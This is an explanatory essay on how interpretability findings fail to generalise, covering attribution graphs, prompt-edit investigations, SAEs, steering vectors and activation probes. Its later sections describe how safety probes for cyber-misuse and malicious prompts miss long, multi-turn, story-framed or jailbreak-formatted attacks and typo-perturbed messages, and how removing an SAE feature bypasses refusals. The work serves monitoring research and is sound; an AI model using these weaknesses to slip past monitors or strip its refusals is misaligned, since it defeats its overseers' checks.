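An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a model takes to turn one prompt into one output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. They trained a more interpretable substitute, with 30 million features, for part of the model. Each graph shows how the features active on a prompt affect one another. The researchers removed weak connections and grouped related features by hand. Because the graphs describe the substitute, they tested the graphs' predictions by changing features in Claude itself.

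Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento".

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". They describe the published examples as success cases and "undoubtedly a biased sample", and add that even these graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves which results were satisfying, so the quarter is a rough figure for those prompts and not an estimate for Claude's traffic.

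A study of rhyming poems shows why failures matter too. After a line ending in "grab it", Claude had features for "rabbit" and "habit" active before it began the next line, which it ended with "rabbit". The researchers found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, Claude may not have planned, or their dictionary may have lacked the right features. Since the successful poems don't show which explanation is correct, the share of poems in which Claude plans remains unknown.

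Failure to find something is even weaker evidence in a safety audit. Suppose a method would reveal a dangerous mechanism in a quarter of the models that have one, and never raises a false alarm. For an auditor who starts with a 10% suspicion, a clean result reduces it only to

0.1 × 0.75 / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9) = 7.7%

The detection rate here is invented, but Lindsey and colleagues similarly conclude that finding no problem using their own method would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

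### Hand-picked and random cases in CHIVE

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) released 20 randomly selected investigations alongside four hand-picked ones. They come from CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a pipeline from the Anthropic Fellows Program that looks for odd behaviour on real prompts and explains it by editing the prompts. CHIVE's explanations are claims about what in the prompt causes a behaviour, not about the model's internals.

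The pipeline first samples 30 responses to each prompt from the model under study. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, and about 9% come from collections of agent and system-prompt transcripts. A second model then screens the responses for unexpected behaviour and sets a yes-or-no question that defines it. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a function called randomNum with parameters named "max" and "min". It gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses.

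In the third step, an agent investigates the cause by editing the prompt, sampling again and counting how often the behaviour recurs. It runs about 10 to 15 experiments per behaviour for the evaluation data. When it renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses, which suggests that the original names had misled Gemma. Finally, a judge model scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the explanation.

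For their evaluation data, Karvonen and colleagues kept only investigations that scored at least 8. If the 20 random investigations come from that data, they all scored at least 8 too. Random selection then prevents anyone from showing only the best of the accepted investigations, but it does not show what the rejected ones looked like. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reuses the pipeline on 4,000 WildChat prompts with the same cut-off, so the same limit applies to its data.

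The pipeline's earlier steps also filter the sample. They exclude prompts shorter than 400 or longer than 8,000 characters, behaviours that occur in fewer than 30% of responses, and behaviours that the screening model rates below 3 out of 5 for unexpectedness. Karvonen and colleagues reviewed the screening model's choices by hand and revised its instructions many times, because a written rubric alone produced dull and repetitive behaviours. The final sample is random only among surprising, frequent and explicable behaviours, so it does not represent how people use the model overall, though it is much broader than a set of examples picked to impress.

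The researchers used these behaviours to test whether interpretability tools help predict what a model will do. A language model acting as the predictor read a transcript and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also consult an SAE, a natural-language autoencoder (trained to describe activations in words) or an activation oracle (trained to answer questions about activations). None of the tools improved on reading the transcript alone, for either target model or any of the three predictor families. When the researchers varied the number of tool calls and token positions on Gemma, the change in AUROC stayed between −0.012 and +0.004.

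For Gemma, 4,714 prompts led to 1,408 investigations and 4,433 claims about edits. Karvonen and colleagues filtered these claims down to 1,294 by requiring a concrete mechanism, a reproducible result, an edit that changed only one thing, and equal numbers of true and false claims. They found no benefit from the tools on the unfiltered claims either.

The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests, where researchers trained a hidden quirk into a model and others tried to find it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that an implanted quirk often stands out because it appears in the activations as a concept that is absent from the prompt. In natural behaviour, the cause is usually something in the prompt, and it appears in the tools' output along with everything else there. The natural-language autoencoder's output included an explicit causal claim for only 0.6% of the edits that changed behaviour.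 Implanted quirks are another kind of chosen case, and the tools' success on them didn't carry over to natural behaviours.

This negative result has limits. The tools could only read activations, because a predictor that could edit the prompt or the activations could simply have run the experiment. In a blog post with the same title, Karvonen and colleagues add that most of the behaviours they tested are simple, and that investigators of real incidents can concentrate on unusually specific or surprising tool outputs, which may be more informative than the average. They recommend treating causal claims from such tools as only suggestive for now. In a comment in *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, an author calls the test fair but expects the tools to be most useful where researchers can't easily vary the input, such as when finding out whether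 a model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested.

### The case for clear examples

A single verified case is enough to prove that something exists, and Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "existence proofs" in this sense. The "rabbit" poem, together with the experiments that changed its ending, is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme in advance, regardless of how many poems the researchers discarded. Estimating how often it plans would require a random sample. The researchers also finalized their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the result.

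Clear cases also make it easier to isolate a cause. Changing two parameter names leaves the rest of a program intact, whereas an edit to a long transcript often changes other things by accident. About a tenth of CHIVE's claims failed the filter that checks whether an edit changed more than one thing.

It is less certain how much clear cases help researchers generate hypotheses. Lindsey and colleagues had expected Claude to improvise its rhymes, and they say their case studies revealed mechanisms they wouldn't have guessed, though they didn't record their guesses in advance. Karvonen and colleagues tested this defence on four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause. They gave two Claude models only a description of each behaviour. For every case, the reported cause was among a model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time. One of the four cases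 was planning in poetry, which Lindsey and colleagues had published in March 2025. The two models' training data ended before the autoencoder paper was published but may have included the earlier paper.

Leavitt and Morcos object that showing a phenomenon exists rarely shows whether it matters to how a network works. In a well-known case, researchers found a single neuron that tracked the sentiment of a text, but when others disabled it, the network could still label sentiment almost as well. Leavitt and Morcos want hypotheses that could turn out false. In their example, the hypothesis "networks contain neurons selective for curves" predicts only that someone will find such neurons. A stronger version predicts that disabling them will reduce accuracy on round objects, and by more for the more selective neurons. They also advise researchers to show where an example lies in the distribution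 of the quantity it illustrates. For a feature, this means showing the whole range of activation strengths along with the passages that activate it most.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in late November 2025, takes a related view based on the team's own experience. It recommends measuring progress on proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that track a larger goal. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, judging them by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations, and felt that it had learned little about whether they were useful. It learned more by testing the prediction that probes built on SAE features would generalise better to unfamiliar data. That prediction turned out to be mostly false, though SAEs did prove useful for discovering unexpected things.

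The team still leaves room for exploration: it suggests following one's curiosity for about two weeks, then using a proxy task to check the findings. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the post appeared, Nanda (2025) presented the approach as an alternative to pursuing complete understanding of a model. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that choosing projects this way discourages important science, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have said beforehand how their theories would be useful. This objection is more about what researchers should study than how they should check their findings.

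Choosing a proxy task also means choosing inputs, and the DeepMind team warns that researchers can optimize too heavily for that task. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail on a model that deceives strategically. The team urges researchers to ask regularly what happens when they test on a different distribution.

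## Experiments that change the inputs under an explanation

Researchers can test whether an explanation holds beyond the inputs it was based on by keeping the model's weights fixed, changing the inputs and checking the explanation again. A different result must then come from the inputs or from the method that produced the explanation.

An explanation can fail on new inputs for three reasons. Suppose a neuron is labelled "song titles" because it is most active on sentences about them in one body of text, but in another it is most active on something else. The label may have been wrong from the start, if the sentences shared that topic for reasons unrelated to the neuron. It may be correct only for the first body of text, where the neuron does track song titles. Or the model may use other components to recognise song titles in the new text.

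| Diagnosis | Test on the original inputs | Test on the new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The explanation fails a stricter test, such as an intervention or a random baseline | It fails again |
| Right but local | It passes | The same components are at work, but the description no longer fits them |
| Different mechanism | It passes | Other components produce the behaviour |

Researchers should drop a wrong explanation, but they can keep a local one if they state the range of inputs it covers. To distinguish a local explanation from a different mechanism, they have to search for the mechanism again on the new inputs, which is a lot of work.

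### Labels that depend on the dataset

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021) studied BERT, a Google language model from 2018 that turns sentences into vectors. They gave it 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the activations of 768 neurons, which are the numbers that BERT's last layer computes for a special token at the start. They then read the ten sentences from each source that activated a neuron most strongly.

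The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. The top sentences in the Wikipedia passages began with a date. In the top sentences from the novels, characters pulled out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who looked at only one of these datasets would have found a convincing label for the neuron.

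People can find patterns in almost anything, so the researchers added two controls. Two annotators read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a top-activating set or a random draw. Some of the top-activating sets came from neurons and others from random directions in activation space.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
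|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) |
| Random directions | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) |

Neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. The most damaging result is that the top sentences for random directions looked as meaningful as those for neurons, even though there is no reason to expect a random direction to represent a single concept.

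Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this to the geometry of BERT's activations. Similar sentences have similar vectors and form clusters, so the sentences furthest along any direction often come from the same cluster. The four datasets also occupy different regions of the space, and a simple classifier could identify a sentence's dataset from its vector. The furthest sentences therefore belong to a different cluster in each dataset. The most distant 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of the top places, but the illusion persisted without them, so unusual sentences weren't the whole cause. Differences between annotators also contributed, as one found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

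The paper distinguishes three ways a model might represent a concept. With a global concept direction, the concept becomes more common as one moves along the direction from any starting point. A dataset-level direction works only in the region where one dataset's sentences lie. A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences with no direction.

To look for directions, they sorted each dataset's sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed one in all four datasets. About 0.5% would do so if trends in different datasets were independent, so some global directions probably exist. But only 6% to 8% of the trends in any one dataset held in all four.

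"Song titles" is wrong as a general description of neuron 221. It might still be right for Quora questions, if questions about songs become steadily more common among them as the neuron's activation rises, but the ten sentences that activate it most can't establish that. The researchers did not change the neuron's activation to see what BERT would do, so they could not test for a different mechanism.

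Image models show a similar dependence. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines methods that explain a classifier by running it on images in which people have labelled objects such as beds and dogs. The paper calls these images a "probe dataset", a term unrelated to the small classifiers also called probes. The team explained one model, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, using two of these datasets, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images).

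The first method predicts the classifier's output from the labelled objects. It explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal and ice rink when used with ADE20k, but by plaything and road when used with Pascal. A second method labels individual neurons, and it gave 60 of 123 neurons very different labels with the two datasets. For example, it labelled neuron 239 "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

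The third method finds a direction in activation space for each concept. For 32 concepts, the average cosine similarity between the ADE20k and Pascal directions was below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet both sets of directions classified their concepts well on images from their own dataset, with average AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.88. This can happen when objects appear in different surroundings in the two datasets. If boxes were mostly on shelves in one dataset and on floors in the other, a direction that detects shelves would identify boxes only in the first. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect differences of this general kind, and note that dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images.

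These concept directions are right, but only for the images that produced them. The object-based explanations are more doubtful even on their own images, because they rest on correlations and can include only labelled objects. One method explained "bathroom" by toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder for a classifier to learn than "bathroom" itself. It is therefore unclear whether the model recognises those objects and infers the bathroom from them.

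Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend explaining a model with labelled images that resemble its training data. By the same reasoning, explaining what a model does in deployment requires labelled inputs that resemble the ones it receives there.

### Faithfulness scores on unfamiliar text

Some methods explain a single output by marking the input words that influenced it most. A common test, called comprehensiveness, deletes the marked words and measures how far the probability of the model's answer falls. Another, called sufficiency, keeps only the marked words and measures how well they preserve that probability.

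In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained BERT to classify reviews from one dataset and tested five such methods on reviews from others. They expected the scores to fall on unfamiliar reviews, but in many cases the scores rose, and those for randomly chosen words often rose too. The table gives comprehensiveness for a model trained on Yelp reviews, using words selected with DeepLift, one of the five methods.

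| Test text | DeepLift | Random words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Full film reviews | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

The apparent improvement disappears when random words are the baseline. This may be because the model's answers are more fragile on unfamiliar text, so deleting almost any words changes them more. In some cases a method did worse than random words. When a model trained on reviews of musical instruments was tested on reviews of groceries, the words with the highest attention scored 0.22 and random words scored 0.27. Only one method, which combines attention with gradients, beat random words on every dataset.

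These methods produce a new explanation for each input, so an explanation hasn't failed just because it holds for only one input. If a method does no better than random words, its explanations are uninformative, and the diagnosis is "wrong". The test doesn't show whether the model used a different mechanism on the new reviews.

Chrysostomou and Aletras also tested classifiers that first select some words and then predict from those words alone. In 9 of 12 transfers to a new dataset, the performance of one such design was not statistically significantly different from that of a classifier that read the full text. With five training runs per model, this is weak evidence that the two perform equally well. In the worst transfer, from Yelp to full film reviews, the design's F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) was 73.3, compared with 84.5 for the full-text classifier.

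### Simplified models and reused circuits

Explanations of a model's internals leave out most of what the model computes. Researchers can check whether the omitted parts matter by building a simplified model without them and comparing its outputs with the original's. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using inputs that differed systematically from the training data.

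Friedman and colleagues first trained small models on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to identify the most recent one still open. The trained models appeared to do this with an attention head that attends to the latest bracket at the current depth. An attention head weights each earlier token by comparing two vectors, a query and a key. They reduced these vectors to the few dimensions that captured the most variation across 1,000 training strings.

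With only four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings with familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost perfect. The original also correctly handled some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that an eight-dimensional simplified model got wrong.

A simplification can also make a model look better than it is. In another version, the head attended only to the highest-scoring earlier bracket. This version matched the original on every test set except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. A researcher who relied on it would have overestimated the original model's accuracy on deeper nesting.

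Results were more mixed for larger models trained to complete Java code. Simplifying an attention head reduced agreement with the original model more on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but deeper nesting in the Java code made no visible difference. Agreement fell most when the simplified head was one that helps copy words from earlier in the function. Simplifying that head alone reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages.

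Features that account for little of the variation can still matter on new inputs. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a small example of a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. The network identified the easy feature perfectly from only the two strongest dimensions of its activations, but its accuracy on the hard feature was at chance unless at least four dimensions were kept.

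Suppose a weak feature decides the answer on 1% of the original inputs and 50% of the new ones. If the simplified model guesses at random between two answers on those inputs, it will agree with the original model on 99.5% of the original inputs but only 75% of the new ones.

The simplified bracket models match the original model only on a limited range of inputs. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the remaining dimensions capture coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, but lose finer detail that the original needs on harder strings. Each layer had only one attention head, so the original model could not have switched to another head in the same layer.

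*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) reports a partly reassuring test of the GPT-2 circuit for the sentence about Mary and John, which Wang and colleagues had found on templated prompts. The researchers made both names occur twice by inserting a short sentence, such as "Mary was happy", before the part in which John gives the drink. A circuit that simply discards the repeated name and outputs the other should fail on these prompts, but GPT-2 small still prefers "Mary" about 89% of the time.

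The table shows the log-probability of the correct name minus that of the wrong one, averaged over 200 prompts of each kind. A higher number means the model assigns the correct name a higher probability relative to the wrong one.

| Prompt | GPT-2 small | Original circuit | Circuit found on these prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John" twice, "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 3.12 (the original) |
| "John" twice, "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
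| "John" twice, "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

On the altered prompts, the original circuit did better than the whole model it was supposed to explain. This happened because researchers test a circuit by replacing everything outside it with average activations, so that only the circuit can respond to the prompt. In the original circuit, the heads that detect repetition receive input only from the second "John". The test therefore kept information about the repeated "Mary" from reaching them, which left "John" as the only name to suppress. When GPT-2 runs in full, that information isn't blocked. The original prompts didn't reveal this flaw in the test because they repeated only "John".

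When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits again on the altered prompts, they found the same 26 attention heads and all 110 original connections. The circuit needed 10 more connections for one extra "Mary" and 20 for two, mostly to carry information about the repeated name to the same heads. The heads therefore kept their roles, which is evidence that the original mechanism generalises and that a different one did not replace it. The rule "discard the repeated name" was correct for the original prompts, but it doesn't determine an answer when both names repeat.

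The new circuits still reproduced only about 77% of the model's preference for the correct name. Both GPT-2 and the new circuit for two repeated names did better when the correct name came first in the sentence, which the simple rule doesn't predict. The altered prompts add only one or two short sentences to a template, a mild change compared with a long conversation about code. Lindsey and colleagues' 2025 attribution graphs avoid templates by explaining one prompt at a time, but each graph needs its own test on other prompts.

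### Dictionaries trained on different text

Many researchers have since moved from neurons to SAE features, which depend on the SAE's training text as well as on the examples people read to label them.

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. They used the Pile, a large collection of general text, for one and LMSYS-Chat conversations for the other. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens, with the same settings and chat formatting. The table shows how much of the variance in the model's activations each SAE reconstructed.

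| SAE's training text | Tested on chat | Tested on general text |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 81% | 74% |
| General text | 75% | 81% |

The general SAE loses about six percentage points on chat on average, but it fails badly on refusals. The researchers calculated a "refusal direction" by subtracting the model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. It took more than 32 features from the general SAE to approximate this direction better than a single feature from the chat SAE did. Removing that single feature's direction from the model's activations also bypassed refusals slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction itself.

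The general SAE's closest feature often responded to words such as "bomb", whereas the chat feature responded mainly at the end of a harmful request. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in general text for an SAE of this size to learn a separate feature for them. Because both SAEs were trained on the same model's activations, the missing feature doesn't mean the model lacked a refusal mechanism. Explaining refusals by the "bomb" feature would be wrong, or at least too coarse, even though the feature responds to mentions of harm.

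A dictionary depends on its random starting values as well as its training text. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the starting values. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared only 30% of their features. A dictionary trained on chat and one trained on general text would therefore probably differ a great deal even if the text had no effect. To isolate the effect of the text, researchers would have to train several SAEs on each dataset and check that SAEs from different datasets differ more than SAEs from the same dataset.

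Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE per dataset, a limitation they acknowledge. Their evidence is somewhat stronger than a single comparison because they also trained SAEs on the base model, the version before chat training. The base-model SAE trained on chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on general text.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an SAE identifiable if independent training runs with unlimited data would give approximately the same features and strengths, apart from their order and sign. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that an SAE can score well on reconstruction with much less data than current large-scale practice uses, but that more data makes the individual features more reproducible. So even if an SAE reconstructs a product's traffic well, another training run might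 not find the same features.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained only on medical text reconstruct activations better than SAEs trained on broader text, and that their features allow more precise steering on medical material. This does not establish whether such an SAE works on medical text in general or only on the texts it was trained on. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) is designed in a way that suits this question, because it trains SAEs and labels their features on one medical collection, then evaluates the SAEs and the labels on five others.

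A large general dictionary may also be enough for some purposes. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used an SAE trained on general documents to study chat conversations with versions of GPT-4o. It found features that control emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave much more broadly. That SAE had about 2.1 million features and was trained on 136 billion tokens, 64 times the features and 340 times the tokens of each Qwen SAE. Its size may explain the better result, but the models and behaviours also differ. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) studies whether detectors built on SAE features also transfer, using features for whether a question is answerable.

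### Steering that works in reverse

Researchers also use steering vectors to make claims about a model. If adding a vector makes the model more honest, they may conclude that the vector represents honesty. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested such claims one input at a time, on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions and two chat models, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b.

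Each question had one answer that showed a target behaviour and one that did not. The researchers recorded the model's activation at each answer, subtracted the second from the first, and averaged the differences over the training questions to get a vector v. On test questions, they added λv to the activation at the last token, for values of λ from −1.5 to 1.5. They measured how strongly the model preferred the target answer at each value and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope, which they call steerability, is positive if the vector works as intended and negative if it has the opposite effect.

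When researchers use the same values of λ for every question, the slope for the average preference equals the average of the individual slopes. Suppose the slope is +2 on 60% of questions and −1 on the other 40%. The average is

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.8

A graph of the average would rise steadily even though steering has the opposite effect on two questions in five.

Tan and colleagues found some questions with a negative slope for every behaviour they examined, and in several datasets almost half the questions had one. They point out that earlier studies had not examined this variation, which may have made steering look more reliable than it was. Reporting the share of inputs with negative slopes alongside the average would reveal the problem.

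Part of the variation came from the answer format. Although the researchers had balanced the data so that the target answer was "A" as often as "B", or "Yes" as often as "No", steering still worked better towards "A" in some datasets and towards "B" in others. This bias explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

They also changed the prompts by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts generally worked on the altered ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But the average effect was weaker on the altered prompts, and some vectors transferred poorly. Transfer tended to be better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. Even though this relationship was weak, it would be a problem in practice because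 people often use steering to produce behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

All three diagnoses may apply here. If the answer letter largely determines the effect, the vector's label is wrong or incomplete. If the vector works only under the original prompts, its label is right, but only for those prompts. Some datasets may also combine several behaviours that the model represents separately, so different questions would involve different mechanisms. Tan and colleagues suggest this may be one reason some behaviours could not be steered at all, but they leave it for later work.

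The experiments measured choices between two answers, so they don't show how often steering would backfire in open-ended conversation. Researchers were still studying the causes in 2026, when the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* investigated them by analysing patterns in the models' activations.

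## Tests of activation probes on unfamiliar kinds of input

Researchers can test a probe on new inputs by freezing it, running it on labelled examples of a different kind and counting its errors. The same error count can have different causes. The probe may have learned a surface cue, such as a word or prompt format that often accompanied the property the probe is meant to detect in the training data. Or it may detect the property well in a few sentences but combine the evidence badly over a long prompt. Reliance on a surface cue calls for different training data, whereas a fault in combining evidence may only need a different probe design.

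### Cyber-misuse probes for Gemini

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind published tests of their cyber-misuse probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Requests for help with cyberattacks are hard to detect because they resemble security professionals' questions and, to a lesser degree, ordinary coding requests. The team used nine kinds of prompt and kept some of them out of training.

| Kind of prompt | Training | Validation | Test |
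|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless prompts, short | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless security questions, short | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless security conversations over several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ordinary harmless prompts, long | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks, short | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks that develop over several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attacks, long | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks in known jailbreak formats | No | No | Yes |
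| Attacks rewritten as stories | No | No | Yes |

No prompt appears in more than one column, and even the short ordinary prompts differ between columns. They include real user traffic without personal details, taken from one Google product for training and from another for validation and testing. The test prompts are all coding requests, which the validation prompts exclude.

The team chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of its error rates on the validation data:

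error = (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Each e is the error rate on one kind of prompt. The weight w is 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. The validation data contain only short ordinary prompts and short attacks, so the threshold minimises

(50 × FPR + 5 × miss rate) / 55

One more percentage point of false alarms counts as much as ten more points of missed attacks. The team originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but raised it because the probes missed so many.

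### Long prompts and diluted evidence

Kramár and colleagues made the long harmless prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens, by attaching whole public code repositories to users' coding requests. They made the long attacks in a similar way, placing a harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last repository. Since both kinds of prompt have the same structure, a probe cannot separate them by length or by the presence of code.

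| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Rolling-window attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Maximum over tokens, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The linear probe's failure follows from its formula. For n tokens with activations x₁ to xₙ and learned weights w, it averages the token scores:

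score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

Suppose that a harmful passage has 50 tokens that score +4 each, that every other token scores −1, and that the threshold is 0. The score of the whole prompt is then

(50 × 4 − (n − 50)) / n = 250/n − 1

A 100-token prompt containing a harmful passage scores 1.5 and raises an alarm. The score falls to 0 at 250 tokens and to −0.9997 at 900,000, which is only 0.0003 above the score of a prompt with no harmful passage, −1. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because the scores of harmless prompts vary by far more than that.

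An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one and learns which tokens to weight more heavily. If each harmful token in the example gets 100 times the weight of a harmless one, the 50 harmful tokens carry as much weight as 5,000 harmless ones. The score then stays above 0 until the prompt reaches about 20,000 tokens, but it falls to −0.97 at 900,000. Learned weights therefore delay the dilution but don't prevent it.

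Taking the maximum over tokens removes the dilution, but extra harmless tokens can still raise the maximum. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold by accident, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 500 tokens raises an alarm 0.05% of the time and one of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. Tokens from the same repository aren't independent, so the second figure is only a rough guide, but the effect is in the same direction as in the table.

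The rolling-window probe computes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest. With equal weights, one stray token scoring +6 among nine scoring −1 gives an average of −0.3, below the threshold. Ten harmful tokens in a row still average +4, however long the prompt is. The team trained this probe only on short prompts, so its better result on long ones came from its design.

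The 82% figure is the worst among several probes that take a maximum. The same design with fewer heads (a head is one set of learned weights) flagged 7.8% of the long harmless prompts. The threshold also matters. When the team gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5, the 20-head probe flagged 23% of the long harmless prompts, but it missed 57% of the attacks in jailbreak formats, up from 8%. The team could not have detected the problem from the validation data, because those prompts were all short.

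Kramár and colleagues also trained an attention probe directly on long prompts, and it worked about as well as the rolling-window probe. But the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the memory of the training hardware, and moving them in and out made training 22 times as expensive.

The long-prompt results are limited evidence about real use. Users' long sessions build up over many turns, and few consist of one short request attached to several repositories. The samples are also small. Nearly all the miss rates for long attacks are multiples of 1/231, which suggests that the team scored 231 of them and that the rolling-window probe missed seven. The error bars on the overall results are wide, and the best designs were statistically indistinguishable. When the team resampled its training runs, the rolling-window probe beat a design found by automated search 51%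 of the time. It beat the linear probe every time, so the main comparison is secure.

Good results on familiar inputs didn't predict which probe designs would work on long ones. On public datasets where the training and test texts came from the same source, the attention probe was among the best designs, with a median AUROC of about 0.98. The rolling-window probe handled length much better than other changes in the input. It missed 26% of the attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of those rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same inputs, missed 14% and 21%.

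The harmless security questions control for surface cues. They include requests to explain a past data breach or review code for vulnerabilities, so a probe that had learned only the vocabulary of hacking would flag most of them. The rolling-window probe flagged 6.7% of the short ones, compared with 0.7% of ordinary prompts. It had evidently learned more than vocabulary, although security topics still raised its false-positive rate about tenfold.

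### Typing errors

Instead of averaging, many simpler probes read a single activation, usually at the last token of the user's message. The model has processed the whole message by then, but the probe depends on one token. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) tested how typing errors affect such a probe. They trained it on activations from Llama-3.1-8B to separate harmless prompts from malicious ones, which included jailbreaks, scams and prompt injections (text meant to override a model's instructions). The 168,440 examples came from 29 public datasets.

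Replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard rotated the activation at the mistyped word by 43° to 56° on average. Ten tokens later, less than 15% of the effect remained. A typo in the middle of a long message therefore hardly affects a probe that reads the last token, but a typo in the final words can greatly change the probe's score.

As a stress test, the researchers combined up to five small errors in each message, mostly near the end: two neighbouring-key typos, a misplaced capital and changes to the final punctuation. These errors changed an average of 3.3 characters per message. At an FPR of 1%, the probe's TPR fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, while its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. The loss in TPR remained after the researchers reset the threshold for the mistyped messages, so poor threshold calibration alone does not explain it.

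The table gives the percentage-point loss in TPR for five designs. The last column is for a harsher test with a typo in every second word.

| What the probe reads | A few errors near the end | A typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Whole message, plain average | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Whole message, attention | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Whole message, maximum | 0.5 | 3.9 |

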